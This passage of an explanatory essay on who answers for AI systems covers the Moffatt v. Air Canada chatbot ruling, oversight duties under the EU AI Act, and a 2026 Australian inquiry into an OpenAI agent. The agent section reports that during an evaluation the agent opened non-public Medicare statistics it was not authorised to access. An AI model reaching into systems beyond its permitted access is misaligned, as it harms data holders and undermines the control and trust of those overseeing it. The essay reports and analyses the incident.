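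In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was the extra cost of the tickets and the rest was interest and fees.

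Rivers did not need to decide whether a chatbot could be responsible for anything, and Air Canada gave him no information about how its chatbot worked. The airline might well have lost even if a human clerk had given the same advice, since employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. The clerk could still have been to blame for carelessness. Air Canada's liability therefore shows that the airline could not use the chatbot as an excuse, but not that the chatbot was blameless. The chatbot also did not have to resolve a value conflict, since a correct answer would have served everyone.

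Legislators can assign duties before anyone suffers a loss. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of them on providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market under their own names. Deployers, the organizations that use the systems in their work, also have duties, as do importers and distributors. Under the rules for high-risk systems, providers must design each system so that people can oversee it, and deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act gives the systems no duties. If its high-risk rules covered the hospital's program, the software company would have to make oversight possible and the hospital would have to appoint a suitable overseer. The company and the hospital would still have to work out how much a promise to a patient should count.

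### Who answered for an AI agent in Australia

On 6 October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about one of its AI agents. In June, during an evaluation of an unreleased model, the agent had opened non-public statistics on a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. The company said the agent had not accessed any personal health records.

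Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for the company after its head, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon began with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had wanted to learn more before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when the committee asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. He conceded that this was a mistake.

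Kwon had not opened the files himself, but he could give the company's reasons, accept criticism of them and promise to act differently. Engineers might work out from the agent's records why it opened the files, but they would be diagnosing a fault, and the committee also wanted somebody to answer for the delay.

The hearing shows who answers when an agent goes wrong, but it is not a case of value conflict. The agent was searching for answers in an evaluation, and nobody argued that opening the files had protected anything of value. OpenAI's delay did not result from a value conflict either, because the company could have warned the government at once and sent further details later, as Kwon said it would now do.

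At the time of the hearing, the government had set up a taskforce and was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering a requirement to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would support. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. The committee could demand the company's reasons only because the company had disclosed the breach.
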